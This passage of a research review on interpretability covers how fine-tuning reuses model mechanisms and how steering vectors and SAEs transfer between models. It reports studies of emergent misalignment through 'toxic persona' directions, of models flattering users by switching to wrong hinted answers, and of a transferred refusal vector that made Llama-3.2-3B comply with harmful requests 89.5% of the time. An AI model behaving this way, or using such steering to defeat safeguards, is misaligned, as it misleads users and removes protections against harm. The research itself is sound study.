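When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a known person, some later attention heads attend to the name and retrieve facts about the person. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names. Adding the unknown-name latent reduced their attention even to familiar names, and adding the known-name latent increased it. The direction thus also helps control whether the model retrieves facts, which is useful in a base model that never refuses.

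Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed this mechanism. That is plausible, since the latents come from the base model and chat training rewards refusal. But the conclusion depends on whether one considers the direction's immediate effect or its effect on the model's output. Perhaps the direction still only stops the lookup, as in the base model, and the chat model has learned to refuse whenever the lookup returns nothing. The direction's immediate effect would then be the same in both models, and the new behaviour would come from later components. To test this, one could add the unknown-name direction to the chat model while holding the attention of the lookup heads at its normal level. If the model still refused, the direction would have a separate route to refusal.

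### Following a wrong hint

Fine-tuning can also change an existing mechanism in more than one way. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one such mechanism through several stages of post-training. They asked models multiple-choice questions and added a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong option. The mechanism consists of attention heads rather than a single direction, but we can still ask whether its inputs or its effects changed.

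In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, restoring the outputs of eight heads to the values they had without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switches, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. The same few heads were largely responsible for the switches across four types of hint.

Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text, although many people blame post-training for this kind of agreeableness. On the same plain-text questions, post-training made four of six models less likely to switch answers. The base models looked more resistant only in chat format, where most of them got few questions right and so had few correct answers to give up.

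Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. In chat format, it switched at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring eight heads, chosen earlier in Meta's own chat model, undid 54% to 73% of these switches. Even without fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised switching from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. This looks like a case of new inputs, in which a mechanism that worked in plain text began to work in chats.

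A single direction could produce much of the same change. The researchers took the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at one early layer and added it to the base model. This raised switching to 87%, compared with 78% in the fully fine-tuned model, while adding a random direction did not raise it. Steering also did some damage, since the steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

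Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, increased the effect of a hint on the probability of the wrong option in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the model from just before this stage and the model from just after it. This moved the effect of a suggested answer in each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

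In one of the two training pipelines, some random control sets of layers moved the effect as much as the chosen layers did. Each of these random sets included a layer with an important head from the mechanism. When the researchers drew new random sets without such layers, none moved the effect by more than 30%, but they adopted this rule only after seeing the first results.

The swap shows that the stronger effect runs largely through attention. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from new attention weights or from shifted activations. Swapping only the queries had a sizeable effect, but a query depends on both the weights and the activation they multiply. In another test, copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into a fully trained model barely changed how often it switched, so these weights, at least, don't explain the difference between base and chat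 models. The causal tests used one pair of 7B or 8B models from each pipeline, and the heads contributed only modestly when models answered in free text.

### Mechanisms that fine-tuning kept

Fine-tuning sometimes improves a mechanism without changing what it does. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it descriptions of seven boxes and asked what one box contained. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the accuracy of two of these versions on this task from 66% to 82%.

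The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task as well as the whole model, even with all other heads' outputs replaced by averages. In the two arithmetic models, the same heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy, nearly nine tenths of what the full models achieved. They also did the same jobs as in the original model. Some worked out the position of the right box, some passed it on, and others used it to fetch the object.

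Prakash and colleagues then patched the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original model, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The original model's later layers had not changed, so they could already use the better information. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning preserved the output side, and most studies of repurposing lack such evidence. However, a new search in the arithmetic models found a larger mechanism of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

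*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a similar result for single directions in models trained to rely on a supplied text when it conflicts with their stored knowledge. A direction computed before this training increased the starting model's reliance on the text by 0.109 more than a matched random direction did. Subtracting the same direction after supervised fine-tuning or DPO suppressed the gains from training, so the direction pushed behaviour the same way in both models.

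### Persona features

The best-known examples of preserved directions come from research on emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, it sometimes starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on pretraining text and searched for latents that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning.

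The most important latent is called the "toxic persona" latent because it normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in the latent's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. In some experiments, its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test questions.

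In terms of the table at the start of this section, the direction's strength $a$ rose and the sign of its effect $g$ stayed the same. By contrast, the toxic neurons became less active after DPO training but kept their output weights.

Wang and colleagues' search for these latents could find harmful effects that fine-tuning preserved, but not new ones. They kept the latents that most increased misalignment when added to the original model, then counted as relevant only those that also reduced misalignment when subtracted from the fine-tuned model. A latent that gained its harmful effect only through fine-tuning would have failed the first test, so the search can't show whether preserved or new effects are more common. Adding a direction to one model and subtracting it from another also doesn't show whether fine-tuning strengthened its effect.

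Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found the same pattern in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Harmful fine-tuning amplified latents for deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to a nearly normal rate of such answers.

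In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, so the choice of directions did not depend on what fine-tuning changed. Nadaf showed the model identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, much of which was shared across four unrelated subjects.

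Adding these directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Nadaf also removed the directions from the residual stream throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Blocking the part of the weight updates that corresponded to the directions made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), so the misalignment depended on the activity of the directions during training.

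These results are strong evidence that the directions could already cause misalignment before fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning depends on the directions, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the training may simply have failed. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the directions may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

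## Maps fitted between separately trained models

A direction transferred between separately trained models can fail because the fitted map carried it over incorrectly, a problem that doesn't arise with direct reuse.

### Fitting the map and moving a dictionary

A map from model A to model B starts from pairs of activations, $x_A$ and $x_B$, on the same texts. When the models split text into different tokens, researchers often use only the last token of each text. They then choose the matrix $M$ and offset $c$ that minimise

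$$\sum \lVert M x_A + c - x_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ makes it ridge regression, which keeps the entries of $M$ small and works better when there are few texts relative to the size of the streams.

A steering vector goes through the map from A to B. A probe needs the reverse map, because it has to read B's activations as if they were A's. An SAE both reads and writes, so it needs both maps. Chen and colleagues fit an upward map ($M_\uparrow$, $c_\uparrow$) from a smaller model A to a larger model B and a downward map ($M_\downarrow$, $c_\downarrow$) back, and train the two to undo each other. They send B's activation down to A's space, apply A's SAE and send the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps amount to a single SAE on B:

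$$W_{enc}' = W_{enc}\,M_\downarrow \qquad\qquad b_{enc}' = W_{enc}\,c_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

$$W_{dec}' = M_\uparrow\,W_{dec} \qquad\qquad b_{dec}' = M_\uparrow\,b_{dec} + c_\uparrow$$

Because each latent keeps its old threshold, an error in the downward map can switch a latent on or off. An error in the upward map changes what an active latent writes.

Chen and colleagues trained the maps to minimize squared error on the activations, a loss that does not depend on the later layers. Training them to preserve next-token predictions would have required backpropagating through the upper half of each model.

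### What least squares keeps and what it loses

Squared error gives the most weight to directions in which B's activations vary most. Suppose B's stream has two independent coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. A map that predicts the first perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second leaves only $1/101$ of the total variance unexplained, about 1%. But if B's output is $x_1 + 20\,x_2$, the second coordinate accounts for $400/500$ of the output's variance, or 80%. The Jacobian argument applies here too, but in this case the fitting procedure itself favours the harmful error.

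The ridge penalty causes a similar loss on A's side. If the fitting texts have a total squared spread $s^2$ along one of the principal directions of A's activations, the penalty multiplies whatever passes along that direction by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 0.99 for a spread of 99, 0.5 for a spread of 1, and 0 for a spread of 0, where the texts do not vary. A steering vector $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ with spreads of 99 and 0 goes through the map as if it were $(0.594,\ 0)$. Researchers usually rescale a mapped vector to full strength before using it, which hides the loss of its larger component.

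A smaller model also has fewer dimensions. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so when an SAE is moved from the first to the second, its decoder cannot write to at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger stream, and its encoder cannot read from at least as many.

### Stitching smaller models to larger ones

Chen and colleagues tested their maps by stitching together pairs of models from the same family. The table gives the next-token loss on web text, in nats. For the last column, they mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and back, then passed the result to the larger model's upper layers.

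| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above | Larger, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

When the smaller model supplied the lower layers, the stitched model's loss was 11% higher than the larger model's in GPT-2, 27% higher in Pythia and 39% higher in Gemma. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. That fits GPT-2, where the stitched model did almost exactly as well as GPT-2 Small, but not Gemma, where the stitched model's loss was much higher than that of the 2B model alone (3.28 against 2.52). The 9B model's upper layers used the mapped activations far less effectively than the 2B model's own upper layers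 used the original ones.

The missing dimensions probably explain only part of this. Mapping the 9B model's activations into the smaller space and back raised its loss by 0.30 nats, compared with 0.92 when the activations came from the 2B model. The upward map also preserves most of the information the 2B model depends on, since mapping its activations up and back raised its loss by less than 1%. The rest of the increase could come from errors in the map along directions that are important for the 9B model, or from the 2B model not computing something the 9B model's upper layers depend on, and stitching alone can't distinguish the two.

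Transferred SAEs fit the new model much worse than they fit the original. When SAEs were transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42 and added loss from 0.50 to 0.85. After transfer from GPT-2 Small to Medium, unexplained variance was 0.39, and added loss rose from 0.08 to 0.96. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using transferred SAEs mainly as a starting point for further training, which in Pythia reached a high level of explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute.

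### Steering into 20 languages

Single directions gave more uneven results. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They steered the two Gemma models with the resulting vectors on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language, and measured how often the response was in the intended language. The table shows seven of the languages.

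| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

The map transferred languages better when they were more common in the web text used to fit it. This is expected from a least-squares fit, because a rare language adds little to the total error. But the two models may also represent common languages more similarly. Refitting the map on text balanced across languages would help separate the two explanations.

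Surprisingly, the French vector mapped from the 2B model worked far better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own French vector did, and the same happened for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The 9B model can evidently answer in French, so the problem must be its own vector or the steering strength. So the target model's own vector is not always a good standard for judging a mapped one.

Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well between the instruction-tuned Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the text used for fitting did not contain the chat template's marker tokens.

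### Structural, semantic and functional features

Chen and colleagues compared individual latents with their transferred versions. For each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by the score that its decoder direction gives the actual next token when passed directly to the output layer. They then correlated these products between the two latents. The correlation is high if the latents are active on the same text in both models and directly promote the same next words.

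Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its meaning. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic otherwise. A latent that marks the last comma in a list, for example, is structural. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred more consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. Feature splitting could produce the same pattern if one latent from the smaller model covers several features of the larger one. The measure also leaves out every path through the later attention heads and MLPs, so a latent could score badly and still keep its main role.

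Two latents in GPT-2 Small looked like entropy features, which change how confident the model is without favouring particular words. Such features write a long vector into directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the residual stream, and the next-token probabilities become more even. After transfer to GPT-2 Medium, both latents still had large activations and still wrote into directions of this kind. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the latents kept their role. This is good evidence that the latents could still play that role, but the check was geometric and did not measure whether activating them changes GPT-2 Medium's confidence.

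Chen and colleagues did test one attention-deactivation feature by intervention. An attention head with nothing useful to contribute often attends to the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 Small, this feature pushed a later head towards that marker, in effect switching the head off. When they removed the feature's contribution to a later head's input in GPT-2 Medium, attention to the marker again fell. But they also observed the transferred feature doing the opposite, acting as an attention-activation feature, which they call somewhat mysterious.

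A single direction can do both, because each head reads it through its own weights. GPT-2 Medium has more than 200 heads above that layer, so a search is likely to find some that respond either way. The second role would be new only if no head in GPT-2 Small responds that way. The map also changed the direction considerably, raising the share of it that lies in directions the output layer ignores from 0.27 to 0.77, though Chen and colleagues count this as preserved.

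### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits maps between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from different families. Across six ordered pairs and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, a mapped probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. A mapped steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The gap is partly an artefact of the probes scoring close to the maximum. On the $d'$ scale, the probes kept only 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance.

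The models may differ more in how they respond to a concept than in how they represent it, but the apparent difference could also come from the map. The paper fitted its maps on encyclopaedia text, where they explained 48% to 70% of the variance, but they explained only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Differences in output also appear when no map is involved. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for the same concepts separately in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts had similar relations to one another in all three models. But when the researchers passed each vector directly to its own model's output layer, the lists of the 20 words most promoted for a concept shared only about one word between models. This overlap is well above chance, and differences in vocabulary account for some of the mismatch. Concepts whose relations to other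 concepts matched better across models did not tend to share more of these words (a correlation of $-0.06$).

### Good retrieval without an effect

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared a map's fit with its causal effect in the same pairs of models. The map was a small neural network trained to convert one model's middle-layer activation for a question into the other model's activation for the same question. A mapped activation counted as a good fit if, among the target model's real activations for 20 held-out questions, the closest was the one for the same question.

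To test the mapped activation's effect, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the mapped one, and let the model write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of the resulting text was closer to the original question than to any other, again out of 20 questions. Control trials used the mapped activation of a different question.

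| Models | Retrieval from the mapped activation | Retrieval from generated text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The chance rate is 5%. All three pairs passed the test of fit, but only one showed an effect, with $p = 0.047$ after correction for multiple tests. In that pair, the text was usually related to the question without answering it. For example, when given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

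Each pair had only 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions, so the seven successes in Phi-3 could come from as few as three questions. Zero successes in 30 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Cárdenas Piepereit ran both Phi-3 and Mistral with weights compressed to 4 bits, so compression alone doesn't explain why only Mistral failed, although it could affect the two models differently.

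A more serious problem is that the injection may not have worked in Mistral. The test had no positive control, such as injecting Mistral's own activation for the question. If that had also failed, we could conclude nothing from the result about the map or about how Mistral uses mapped activations. The test also used a base version of Mistral, which may respond less usefully to the bare prompt "Answer:" than the instruction-tuned Phi-3 does.

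The choice of layer could also be responsible. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) moved a refusal vector from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and used it to make the larger model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 89.5% of requests with a learned pairing of layers, but on 0.3% with a map between layers at the same relative depth, the kind used in Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment. When the target was Qwen2.5-7B, the equal-depth map did better, succeeding on 44.2% of requests compared with 19.0% for the learned pairing. A failed transfer at a single layer is therefore weak evidence about two models.

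### Low cosine with a strong effect

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for six emotions in models that process both text and images. It then fitted orthogonal maps, which can only rotate and reflect, between two models' activations on 3,000 images. One map used photographs of neutral faces and another used ImageNet, a general image collection. Neither used the emotion vectors or their labels.

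They then added the mapped vectors to the target's activations while it processed an image of a face, and measured the change in the log-probability of each emotion word. The table shows the results for vectors mapped from Ministral-3-8B into Qwen3-VL-8B. The cosine is between each mapped vector and Qwen3-VL's own vector of the same kind.

| Injected vector | Cosine | Matching emotion | Other emotions (average) |
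|---|---|---|---|
| From text, no map | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| From text, neutral-face map | 0.21 | +2.83 | −0.45 |
| From text, ImageNet map | 0.29 | +3.01 | −0.47 |
| From images, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| From images, Qwen3-VL's own | | +4.96 | −1.43 |

Adding the mapped text vectors raised the right emotion and lowered the others, and subtracting them did the reverse. The same held for all four ordered pairs that included Ministral-3, with cosines between 0.18 and 0.29, which are low but far above chance in streams of this size.

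Such slight agreement is enough partly because the steering was strong and its effect levelled off. At a fifth of the strength, Qwen3-VL's own image vectors still had a third of their effect (+1.66 against +4.96), so a vector that shares only a small component with them can still have a large effect. Much of each vector also seems to be irrelevant to the later layers. Xing and colleagues split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part inside a small subspace shared by three models and a remainder outside it. The shared part had a cosine of only about 0.6 with the whole vector, yet it steered slightly better than the whole, while the remainder had almost no effect.

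Even within Qwen3-VL alone, emotion vectors from text and from images had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.31, so the maps are not the main cause of the low cosines either. The two sets of vectors still steered about equally well. But these results all concern one-word judgments about faces, and the vectors were half as long as the average activation, so it's unclear whether the result would hold for weaker steering or more complex behaviour.

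### Effects that a random direction can produce

A strong effect isn't enough to show that a direction transferred, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and all four began putting code into answers to unrelated questions. Syed computed a direction for each model by subtracting its average activation before fine-tuning from its average after. Removing each direction from its own model cut the number of responses with code by 21 to 51 out of 115.

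Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models. The table shows how accurately each mapped direction separated the target model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and how it changed the number of responses with code.

| Source → target | Separation | Change in responses with code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 77% | −46 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% | −43 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% | −25 |
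| Gemma → Llama | 87% | −23 |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% | −20 |
| Ministral → Llama | 92% | −13 |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% | −1 |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% | 0 |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% | 0 |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% | 0 |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% | 0 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% | 0 |

Separation did not predict the effect. The six directions that reduced code had an average accuracy of 82.5%. The five that failed, leaving out Qwen → Gemma, averaged 84.6%. (The accuracies for Gemma as a target are very uncertain.)

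The six successes were also not specific to the mapped directions. In every case, a random direction of the same length, or a direction at right angles to the mapped one, had at least half the mapped direction's effect. Within a single model, such controls changed at most 2 responses, apart from a borderline result in Gemma. Random directions thus had little effect on the target models when their length matched that of the models' own vectors, but more when it matched that of the mapped vectors. The simplest explanation is that the maps produced much longer vectors.

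Syed's experiment is a hard test of transfer. Syed collected activations from only 115 prompts, very few for fitting a map between streams with well over a thousand dimensions. Syed also intervened after the last layer, where the direction can affect only the output layer, so the results provide little evidence about how middle layers would respond.

Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, reports more success. Steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, and less well in smaller ones. But as Pinto notes, Agarwal measured transfer by a win rate at one chosen steering strength, so a vector that only needs a higher strength could look like one that doesn't work.

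### Fitting the map where the direction operates

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, dealt with most of these problems in a study of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used only targets in which the native direction had a clear effect, compared every mapped direction with random ones, and varied the texts used to fit the map. They moved a refusal direction, which they added to make the target refuse harmless requests, and a correctness direction, which picks the right answer in multiple-choice tests. With $E_0$ for the result without any direction, they report the recovery

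$$R = \frac{E_{\text{mapped}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Correctness, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| General questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| General, plus prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |
| Random direction | 1% | −6% | −150% |

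For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, which needed no labels from the target model, were enough to raise recovery to 102%. For correctness, recovery was only 16%, even though the general questions included 600 from ARC, a test of school science. The correctness direction reads a question followed by a proposed answer, but the general texts contained only questions. Recovery depends on whether the fitting texts produce the kind of activation that the direction is meant to read or change.

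Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. They multiply each component of the direction $\delta$ by the ridge factor $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, then divide the length of the result by the original length. The vector $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ from the earlier example has a coverage of 0.594, because the fitting texts do not vary along its larger component. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly on the fitting texts, a mapped direction differs from the native one only because of the uncovered part. Across more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage was associated with higher recovery.

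So fit can predict effect, provided researchers measure it for the direction in question and on the right texts. Poor coverage may explain several of the failures above, including the rare languages in Gemma and perhaps Syed's directions. This explanation is also consistent with an earlier success in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025), which transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) using maps trained on each task's own data. Model size seems to matter less than Agarwal's results suggested, since the two smallest targets Armstrong and colleagues tested, both under 1.7 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%.

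However, high recovery is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. When the fitting texts include harmful and harmless prompts, the map is fitted to B's representations of both. If it fits them well, it turns the difference between A's average representations of the two kinds of prompt into roughly the same difference in B, which is B's own refusal direction. A must represent the two kinds of prompt differently for this to work, but it need not use that difference to refuse.

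A refusal direction that barely works in Mistral-7B can make other models refuse almost as well as their own directions do. Mistral's own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless requests, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded it as a target for refusal but kept it as a source. With 16 prompts of each kind, 97% of all runs recovered at least 80% of the effect of the target's own direction. Mistral was the source in a tenth of all runs, so most of its directions must have reached that level too.
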